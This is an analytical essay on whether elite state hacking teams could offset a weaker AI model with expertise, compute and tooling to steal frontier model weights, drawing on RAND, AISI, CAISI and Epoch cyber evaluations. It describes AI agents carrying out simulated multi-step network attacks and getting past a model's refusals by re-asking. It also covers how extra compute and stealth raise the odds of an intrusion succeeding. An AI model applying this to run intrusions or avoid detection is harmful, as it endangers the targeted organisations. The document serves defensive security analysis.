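# Whether elite state hackers can make up for a weaker AI model with expertise, compute and tooling

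## The question, the two sides and the terms

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines without the developer's restrictions, so the companies that build the most capable models have to guard the weights against theft, including theft by governments. Attackers and defenders both now use AI. A model can search code for security flaws, write software that exploits them, or read through logs for signs of an intruder, and newer models generally do this better than older ones. The developer has a head start because it can use its newest model before anyone else does.

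Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that it has not released. It uses many copies of the model to look for flaws in the company's code, check how its servers are set up and watch its network. A state hacking team wants to steal the model's weights. The best model the team can run in private is some months older and weaker, but the team employs hundreds of skilled people, can pay for a lot of computing, has built its own software around its model, and has a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about. The question is whether those assets can make up for the weaker model. If they can, the laboratory's lead in AI gives it little protection against the attackers it has most reason to fear.

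### Terms

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND explained why a thief would want a model's weights more than its training data or code. The weights are the product of training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, about four for every three words.) A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so they are harder to steal unnoticed than a document or a password.

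An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download, run privately and modify. A *closed* model is available only through its developer, who can monitor, restrict or withdraw it. A state team that plans to steal from an AI company has reason to avoid that company's closed models, because every request would pass through the company's servers. Its safest choice is an open-weight model or one built in its own country, though some state hackers have risked using closed models. The *model gap* is the difference in hacking ability between the attacker's model and the defender's, which people usually state in months of lag.

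*Inference* means running a trained model, and *inference compute* is the computing power this takes. A *token budget* caps how much a model may read and write in one attempt. In *Tipping the Scales*, Withers (2025) pointed out that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, kept improving as they ran for longer, sometimes for hours. To that extent, spending more on inference compute buys more ability. Developers at the time were launching their best models at tens of dollars per million output tokens. At $20 per million, $1 million buys 50 billion output tokens, enough for many attempts to hack one company.

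*Scaffolding*, also called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, roles and checks. Withers cites Google researchers who raised language models' performance on a bug-finding challenge twentyfold by giving them standard coding tools and a framework in which they could explore and correct themselves. Any score measures a model together with its scaffold, so a comparison between two models means little if one of them had much better tooling.

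An *exploit* is working code that turns a software flaw into control over a system. A *zero-day* is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. RAND puts the market price of a single zero-day at between $10,000 and $2.5 million. It also cites its 2017 finding that a median of five years passes between an exploit developer discovering such a flaw and an outsider detecting it. Stockpiled zero-days therefore tend to stay usable for years, or did before AI models began searching for the same flaws. *Uplift* is how much having AI improves a person's or team's results.

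### The state team

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up from the same organisation, reprinted the definitions:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist |
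| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicate, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored group |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operation of a leading cyber power |

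*Elite state operators* are the teams that can reach OC5. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year at OC4, but they reserve OC5 for a handful. An attempt to steal a frontier model's weights could plausibly be one of these, though outsiders can only guess. Teams at OC4 and OC5 include spies and specialists in physical break-ins as well as hackers, and their state gives them legal cover and intercepted communications.

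RAND then listed 38 routes to a model's weights, in nine groups. Eight of the routes are probably out of reach for anyone below OC4. A better model helps with some routes, such as finding zero-days, writing convincing phishing messages or breaking the machine-learning software that serves the model. It helps much less with others. Seven routes involve physical access, from an infected USB stick left in a car park to soldiers taking over a data centre. Five go through people: bribes, extortion, recruits whom the attacker trains and places in jobs, financial or legal leverage over the company, and access that the company's own leaders approve. Three go through suppliers. A model would help an attacker slip malicious code into an open-source package, because that is programming work. But it would have added little when the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker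 of cipher machines, and gained access to the secrets of dozens of countries for decades.

These groups make up 15 of the 38 routes, but that count doesn't measure how often each route would work. Experts at Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' 2025 workshop consistently gave human intelligence the highest priority, but they were considering the theft of algorithmic insights, which an employee can give away in a conversation. Model weights run to terabytes, so an insider would still have to get the file out or give someone else the credentials to do it, and at that point hackers and their tools would matter again.

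Some of the team's digital advantage also doesn't depend on a model. RAND treats access to large numbers of zero-days as a separate route, because monitoring software and a few extra layers of defence may stop an attacker with two zero-days but fail against one with fifty. It points to a Chinese law that requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before they tell the software's maker, and expects the government to see most flaws reported from China before a patch exists. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about this route, and more generally about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do.

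They disagreed about defence too. Some thought that security designed against criminal syndicates and insiders would hold against everybody, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that reliable protection against OC5 was "currently not possible". If that is right, the laboratory in the example starts at a disadvantage, and its stronger model has to improve its defences rather than just preserve them.

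A Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 showed in 2023 how far a state team could get without AI agents. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, the group had obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens, which prove a user's identity to a mail server. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's business mail service checked tokens gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Two years earlier, it had entered Microsoft's corporate network through an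 engineer whose firm Microsoft had bought, and had looked for material on identity systems. Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. It suspects that this earlier intrusion is connected with the stolen key but has no specific evidence. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, and nine months after discovering the 2023 intrusion it still did not know how the group had got the key.

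That shows patience and specialist knowledge, but against a poorly defended target. The Board called the intrusion preventable. Microsoft had stopped replacing its old consumer keys in 2021, after an outage, and had no automatic alert for keys that were overdue for replacement. The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intruders, through a custom alert on a log that came only with a premium licence. A capable model might find flaws like the old key and the careless check if someone pointed it at the right systems, so the same operation could go differently against a laboratory that routinely uses a model this way.

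### The compensation argument

The case for thinking that the model gap matters little against such teams has three premises:

1. Expertise, inference compute and scaffolding each raise the results that a team gets from a weaker model.
2. Together they raise those results enough to cover the gap to the defender's model.
3. The defender's stronger model gains nothing comparable from the same inputs.

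It would follow that a laboratory's lead in models gives it little protection against elite state operators.

Premise 1 is the easiest to believe. Researchers have tested it for compute by giving one model increasingly large token budgets, and for tooling by putting weaker models into tools built by experts. The main evidence on expertise comes from trials in which experts and novices work with and without AI. These trials are a less direct test because they measure how much a model helps an expert, while the argument depends on how much expert help improves a model's results.

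Expertise, compute and tooling could all help and still not make up for a weaker model, so premise 2 needs separate evidence. Measurements of the lag between models show how large the gap is. Tasks that weaker models fail even with generous help are evidence against the premise, and real operations by state groups show what the combination achieves in practice. The gains measured in separate experiments can't simply be added up, because the inputs overlap. Good scaffolding, for example, is partly an expert's guidance written as software. Experts are also scarce. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, lists the difficulty of assembling expert-level capacity among the reasons cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting strategic effects. A hacker who spends weeks making up for a weak model can't work on other targets in that time, so an agency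 could do this for an OC5 operation but not a hundred times a year.

Premise 3 looks the weakest. A laboratory also has good engineers, its own scaffolding and a great deal of computing power. If another million dollars of tokens helps the older model, it presumably helps the newer one too, and the gap remains. The premise therefore needs some asymmetry between the two sides. Diminishing returns would create one if the stronger model had already found most of what there was to find. Withers argues that cost creates another, because a defender has to run its model over everything an intruder might try, while an attacker can pick a small part. If their budgets are equal and the defender has a thousand systems to cover, an attacker who picks one can spend a thousand times as much on it. But Withers is writing about defenders in general. A laboratory can reduce the number of systems that touch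 the weights, as RAND urges, and concentrate its spending on those that remain.

Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, holds nearly the opposite of premise 3. He argues that attack depends on deception and defence on detection, and that AI models are good at detecting but poor at deceiving. Top-tier attackers save some time with AI but gain little ability to break into hard targets. They may do worse, because models make mistakes and fall back on well-known tools that defenders recognise. Large defenders gain more because their models have more data to work on. If he is right, a better model helps the laboratory more than it helps the thief. But his view also implies that a top team is hurt by the quality of the defender's model and loses little by having an older one itself, since AI would add little to its attacks anyway. Most of his evidence predates early 2025,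 and his claim that language models struggle to write original exploits is the one most likely to be out of date. The most direct evidence on premise 3 comes from defenders who have used a stronger model than their attackers had.

### Three meanings of "match"

People who say that a well-equipped team can match a stronger model may mean different things. The least demanding claim is that the team finds the same flaws, which is fairly easy to test by giving both sides the same code and comparing their lists. Equal totals can mislead, since two lists of ten flaws may have none in common. Withers asks whether stronger models find everything that weaker ones find, or whether weaker ones sometimes catch what stronger ones miss, as happens among human researchers. If weaker models do catch some of those flaws, the attacker doesn't need to match the laboratory, because one serious flaw that the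 laboratory overlooked may be enough. If they don't, a laboratory that searches first and patches quickly leaves the weaker model little to find.

Completing the same attacks requires more. The team has to turn a flaw into an exploit and then chain further steps until it reaches its goal. Researchers test this on a *cyber range*, a simulated network. Small differences in reliability compound along the chain. Suppose an attack takes ten independent steps and allows no retries. A model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time completes the attack in about 35 per cent of runs, while one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time completes it in about 90 per cent. Experts could therefore help a team with a weaker model a great deal, because they need to take over only at the steps where the model gets stuck.

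The meaning that matters to the laboratory is success against a defended target, where people and software are watching and the team has to get a file of terabytes out of the building. RAND's measures against state attackers include hardware limits on how fast data can flow out, and four independent layers of security at OC4 or eight at OC5. A failed attempt does little harm to the team on a practice range but may raise the alarm on a live network, so using compute to make more attempts helps less there, except where the team can rehearse on its own copies of the software. A team can also succeed in this sense by bribing an administrator, without matching the laboratory's model at anything. Public evidence is scarcest for this meaning. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

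## How far Chinese and open-weight models trail: the British and American measurements

Whether a state team can make up for a weaker model depends first on how much weaker the model is. Three organisations published estimates of this gap in 2026 by comparing open-weight models with closed ones. The strongest open-weight models they tested came from the Chinese companies Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, maker of the GLM series), DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi). The closed models ahead of them came from the American companies Anthropic (maker of Claude, in versions such as Sonnet, Opus and Mythos) and OpenAI (maker of GPT). The estimates therefore also measure how far publicly released Chinese models trailed American ones, although teams from other countries could download the same open-weight models.

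### From test scores to months

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, was its first public estimate of the lag. AISI gave each model 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, attacking a website, breaking a cipher or working out what a compiled program does. It sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need:

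| Level | Experience in security | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little, but a technical background | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI then averaged the success rates, looked for a closed model with a similar score and counted the months between the two release dates.

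Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older. When AISI ran similar tests internally on open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with a much larger budget of 50 million tokens per task, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models. So on short tasks, giving both sides more compute didn't change the gap. This counts against the compensation argument, which depends on extra compute helping the weaker model more.

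AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), arrived at the same four months for GLM-5.2 by a different method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) pools several benchmarks, one of them a set of 285 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. To combine them, CAISI uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. On its scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

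odds for model A ÷ odds for model B = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

If model B has an even chance at some task and model A is 400 points better, A's odds of success are ten to one, a chance of about 91 per cent. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, from February, but was still far behind the best closed models of the spring. It solved 39 per cent of the capture-the-flag challenges, while Claude Mythos Preview solved 66 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 70 per cent.

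A lag in months can hide a shortfall of that size. It measures how long ago the best closed models were as capable as the open-weight model is now, but not how much closed models have improved since. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were released in April 2026, and AISI counts them among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has observed. By the time GLM-5.2 caught up with February's models, a defender could have had a much better one. AISI warned that its July figure did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump.

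### A whole attack: "The Last Ones"

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines on four subnets, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, using at most 100 million tokens per run. AISI usually gives each model ten runs and reports the average number of steps completed.

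GLM-5.2 reached step 7 on slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and this gives the upper end of AISI's "4 to 7 months". V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and itself behind the frontier. V4-Pro must therefore have trailed the frontier by more than seven months on the range, so the headline figure understates its lag.

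Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Four closed models had completed it in earlier tests, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. A version of Mythos Preview had already completed it six times in May, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

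On a live network, any of the other nine runs might have alerted the defenders. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access and told it to.

K3 also did much worse than the American models at building exploits. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, might explain the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of advanced hacking. This explanation relies on a guess about how Moonshot trained K3. Whatever the cause, Moonshot improved quickly. Three months later, K3's successor scored more than twice as high as K3 on Moonshot's own exploit test.

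The lag is probably longer on the range than on narrow tasks because small differences in reliability compound over the range's 32 steps. AISI could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for one step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI also treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

A state team could probably fix either cause, with an expert for the hard step or with scaffolding that stores the plan and the passwords collected so far. With that help, GLM-5.2 might well have performed on the range as its narrow-task scores suggest, and then four months would be a better estimate of the team's lag than seven. AISI tested models working alone, so it has no figures for models with this kind of help.

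"The Last Ones" also leaves out most of what makes a real attack difficult. It has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers built a route to the goal into the network, so a persistent model always has something to find. A realistic defence could lengthen the lag if stronger models are better at avoiding detection, or shorten it if an experienced team already knows how and can direct a weaker model accordingly.

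### The autumn estimates

The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines scores from different cybersecurity benchmarks. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 160. GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157, while two models from April, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, scored 162 and 165. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, concluded that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Some of the index scores are based on only a few tests.

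Epoch's figure is higher than AISI's partly because Epoch appears to count back from October, when it published, while AISI counts back from the day the open-weight model came out. GLM-5.3 was available by 17 September, when CAISI published an assessment of it, so AISI's method would shorten Epoch's figure by about a month. Epoch's method may suit an attacker's position better, because a team has to use the model it has until a better one arrives, while closed models keep improving. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both reached 171 on the index, 11 points above GLM-5.3.

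In tests separate from the index, the security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

AISI measured the gap again in December, using three new ranges with stronger security measures. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a Moonshot model from October with an Anthropic model from June, which puts the lag at about four and a half months. AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

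*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results for each range. The first, Doing Life, is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, weaker login methods disabled and cryptographically signed traffic. The attack takes 23 steps. K3.1 Pro finished it in three of ten attempts and reached step 20 on average, while Mythos 5 finished it in two of ten and reached step 19 on average. In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no passwords and must get in through a vulnerable website. K3.1 Pro finished that version once in ten attempts, and Mythos 5 never got beyond step 21. Neither model completed the third range, Zero Energy, which has no planted attack route.

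Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. If a model succeeds three times in ten, its true success rate could be from about 7 to 65 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). The similar averages on Doing Life make a very large difference there unlikely, but AISI accepts that it can't rule out a modest one. Both models failed on Zero Energy, so those results don't show which is better. The new ranges had no active defenders, no penalty for alerts and no cloud services, and AISI did not test other skills such as exploit development.

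Even so, the December results largely settle the question AISI left open in July. Mythos 5 improved only modestly on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. If K3.1 Pro is on a par with Mythos 5, at least one open-weight developer had repeated most of the April jump about six months later.

### Do the tests get the best out of open-weight models?

All these estimates would be too high if the testers got less out of the open-weight models than out of the closed ones. *Elicitation* is the work of finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's full ability. A model that reasons at length may hit a token limit before it finishes, and one that gets worse as its working text grows may need scaffolding that keeps trimming that text. Testing every model the same way can put such models at a disadvantage.

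AISI partly concedes this, writing that its July setup "likely slightly underestimates" the maximum capability of open-weight models because it had not tried to optimise for them. It published no measurement to support "slightly". CAISI found a small example in mathematics, where scores on its benchmarks were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a special prompt from Z.ai. AISI's rerun with 50 million tokens makes it unlikely that a tight token limit explains the lag on narrow tasks, but it doesn't rule this out for the ranges, where a run uses far more tokens.

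A team that builds its setup around one model can get serious results. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes using GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox through flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. But a laboratory could build an equally careful setup around its own, stronger model. Better elicitation shortens the lag only if the open-weight model has more unused ability than the closed one. That is plausible for AISI's tests but much less certain when both sides have tuned their tools.

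When UK AISI and CAISI compared K3 with American models, they also disabled the closed models' system-level safeguards, which normally block hacking requests. A criminal with an ordinary subscription would therefore find the closed models less useful than they were in these tests. But a laboratory can turn off its own safeguards, so the comparison is fair for a defender. Refusals hardly affected the open-weight models. V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's narrow tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI got past these refusals by asking again.

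### From the public lag to the real gap

AISI and Epoch can compare only models that they can test, and they date them by their release. In a real contest either side may have something better. A rough correction would be:

real gap = public lag + the laboratory's private head start − the state's private head start

If a laboratory uses a model for three months before releasing it, for instance, and the state has no private model of its own, a public lag of 4 to 7 months means a real gap of 7 to 10 months.

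Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations that were securing important software. A model of the same class went on general release in June. Anthropic therefore had this level of ability about two months before the public did, and longer if we count its internal use before April. Measured from April instead of June, K3.1 Pro was about six months behind rather than four and a half. The gap was closer to seven months for anyone who needed to run K3.1 Pro privately, because its weights came out only in November.

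In the Anthropic paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) described the restricted release of Mythos Preview as a head start for defenders. They thought this head start had ended by September, after five months, because GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without human help. But GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index.

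A Chinese state team might, however, have a better model than Chinese companies publish. Moonshot's account of how it prepared K3.1 Pro shows that such models exist. The company found that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily during training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the training text and to security tasks in the later stage of reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error. For the public version, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

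Moonshot then compared that version with one trained on all the data. Its test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model has chosen. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports Moonshot's scores for two other models. The odds in the last column follow from the scores.

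| Model | Tasks solved | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July) | 33.3% | 0.5 to 1 |
| K3.1 Pro, public version | 81.0% | 4.3 to 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 6.0 to 1 |
| K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | 9.5 to 1 |

The odds rose more than eightfold in the little over three months between K3 and the public K3.1 Pro. Filtering cut the odds by slightly more than half, equivalent to about five weeks of progress at Moonshot's pace. The estimate is crude because it rests on one company's in-house test, but it suggests that the unfiltered version would shorten the state's lag by weeks rather than many months.

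The advantage may be smaller still in practice. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, did better on the same test than the filtered K3.1 Pro, so half of what Moonshot took out was available elsewhere. A team with the public weights could also train them further on its own hacking data. Moonshot has not said it gave the unfiltered version to anyone, and there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has it.

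Anthropic had Mythos-class ability at least two months before the public did, and Moonshot's filtering offsets about one month of that head start. On these figures, a public lag of 4 to 7 months would mean a real gap of roughly 5 to 8 months. That estimate would be too high if a government has secretly trained a much stronger hacking model, and too low if a laboratory kept its best model private for longer.

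## Buying performance with inference compute: the token-budget experiments

A state team whose best model is five to eight months behind can let that model work for longer or run it on the same problem many times. Both use more tokens but require no extra hacking skill, so researchers can measure the effect by raising only the token limit. Until late 2025 the effect was small, because models lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from mistakes.

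AISI and Irregular tested whether this had changed. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each organisation ran models from before and during November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks, with far higher limits than testers usually set. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, in each of which the model acts and reads the result. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, AISI added a compaction tool that let it keep track of more of its history.

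Success rates kept rising as token budgets grew, and they rose more for newer models, which benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. For about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to measure success rates precisely, and AISI could not say how much of the gain came from the scaffold.

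Performance rose logarithmically with the token budget, with each doubling adding about the same number of percentage points. Going from 1 million to 2 million tokens therefore helped about as much as going from 25 million to 50 million, which took 25 times as many additional tokens.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges: a 32-step attack on a corporate network, called "The Last Ones", and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In these longer attacks, progress again rose with the logarithm of tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no plateau, and required no particular skill from the operator.

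Newer models also got further on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps of the corporate attack on average, and Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. The best single run at any budget reached step 22. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

### How many tokens a better model is worth

If success rises with the logarithm of tokens, we can work out how much compute makes up for a given difference in quality. Suppose that

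success rate = a + b × log₂(tokens)

where *a* depends on the model and *b* is the number of percentage points that each doubling adds. If two models have the same *b* and one is *g* points behind, it catches up by using 2^(g/b) times as many tokens.

In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings of the token budget, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, a model 10 points behind would need about 3.6 times as many tokens to match the stronger one. It would need about 13 times as many if it were 20 points behind, and about 48 times as many if it were 30 points behind.

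These multiples are illustrative, because AISI chose the two success rates to make a point about testing. Its measured result suggests that the side with the weaker model would need a larger multiple. If 8 per cent of tasks became solvable between 10 million and 50 million tokens, each doubling of the token budget added about 3.4 percentage points, and making up 10 points would take 7.5 times the tokens. This is only a rough check, because the 8 per cent figure covers tasks solved at all rather than average success.

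Another estimate compares extra tokens with months of model progress. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking task, in hours of expert work, at which a model succeeds half the time. With 2 million tokens, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of about three hours, and this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. An online summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, reports that rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with 10 million tokens raised its figure from 3.1 hours to 10.5. On the 5.7-month trend, this fivefold increase in the token budget produced the same gain as about ten months of model progress.

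Ten months is more than the five to eight that the state team has to make up, so this is the strongest available evidence that compute can compensate for a weaker model. It slightly overstates the effect of compute, since the model got a second try at everything it had failed. It also compares a model on a large token budget with newer models on a small one, and a laboratory has no reason to keep its own model on a small budget.

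The cost also looks manageable. AISI calculated what a 100-million-token run on a range would cost at the developers' advertised prices. The other figures in this table follow from those prices and the illustrative multiple of 3.6.

| | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | $85 | $46 | $1.19 |
| 3.6 times as many tokens | – | $167 | $4.31 |
| Tokens for $85 | 100 million | 185 million | 7.1 billion |

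Making up 10 points with GLM-5.2 would therefore cost about twice as much as the Opus 4.6 run. With V4-Pro it would cost almost nothing, and $85 would buy 71 times as many tokens, or 33 extra points by the formula. I would not trust the 33-point figure, because nobody has shown that V4-Pro keeps improving over billions of tokens.

On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

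Larger gaps are much harder to close with extra tokens. If the 59 per cent gain applied to Opus 4.6 on "The Last Ones", ten times the tokens would take it from 9.8 steps to about 15.6, a gain of 5.8. Kimi K3 averaged 11.5 steps fewer than the best American models on that range. If it also gained 5.8 steps from each tenfold increase, it would need about a hundred times the tokens to catch up, or 10 billion per run. That would cost only $4,600 at GLM-5.2's price. But an agent in a test described below took just over three hours to use 50 million tokens, and at that speed 10 billion would take about 25 days.

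A 59 per cent gain on GPT-4o's 1.7 steps is one step, so it would need eight successive tenfold increases in tokens, or a hundred million times as many, to get as far as Opus 4.6 did on 10 million. Extra compute may make up for some months of model progress, but on these figures it can't make up for a year and a half.

### Many attempts at the same target

A team can also spend its tokens on repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

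1 − (1 − p)^k

K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten runs. If its true success rate is one in ten (p = 0.1), 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, at a cost of about $1,000 at GLM-5.2's price. With p = 0.01, the team needs about 230 attempts for the same chance, and with p = 0, no number of attempts is enough.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine also averages 10 per cent, but repeated attempts would not raise its success rate. In AISI's example, one 50-million-token run with a 30 per cent chance of success costs the same as 25 runs of 2 million tokens with a 5 per cent chance each. If the short runs were independent, at least one would succeed 72 per cent of the time, and long runs would be a waste of money.

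*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a later AISI study, compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the budget. On three benchmarks of programming, command-line work and advanced mathematics, splitting the budget raised the share of solved tasks by only 3 to 6 percentage points. Short attempts often ended before the model had made any real progress. The study did not make this comparison for hacking tasks, but the solutions that came late in AISI's runs suggest that some of those tasks need long runs too.

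Repetition also requires a way to recognise success. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, by the security researcher Heelan, showed in January 2026 that exploit development is well suited to this. Heelan gave agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, and asked for exploits under six sets of conditions. A script checked each exploit, for instance by waiting for the hacked program to open a network connection it could not normally make. The agents wrote more than 40 working exploits. Most runs had a limit of 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 used 50 million tokens on the hardest exploit, at a cost of about $50, or $150 including the other agents running alongside it.

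Heelan concluded that a state's capacity to hack would soon depend on how many tokens it could process rather than how many hackers it employed. But he tested the models on QuickJS, which is at least ten times simpler than the JavaScript software in Chrome or Firefox. And although each model had ten runs, Opus 4.5 never solved two of the six scenarios, while GPT-5.2 solved all six.

Heelan also limits the prediction to work that an agent can do offline, on its own copy of a program. Moving between machines, keeping access and taking data out all involve some trial and error on the real system, where one wrong action can expose the whole operation.

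The repeated-attempts formula changes when failures have consequences. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability *q* of raising an alarm that ends the operation. A team that keeps trying until it succeeds or gets caught then succeeds with probability

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

| Success rate per attempt | Offline: attempts needed for a 90% chance | Live: half of failures raise the alarm | Live: one failure in 20 raises the alarm |
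|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 18% | 69% |
| 30% | 7 | 46% | 90% |
| 70% | 2 | 82% | 98% |

Offline, a weak model needs only more attempts to succeed, but on a closely watched network the team with the 10 per cent model fails about four times in five however much compute it has. Stealth helps this team more than extra tokens do. If only one in 20 of its failures sets off an alarm, the 10 per cent model does better than a 30 per cent model that sets off an alarm at every second failure. That stealth depends on the team's experts rather than its computing budget. An alarm also need not end a state's operation. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that patient attackers can recover and learn from failed attempts.

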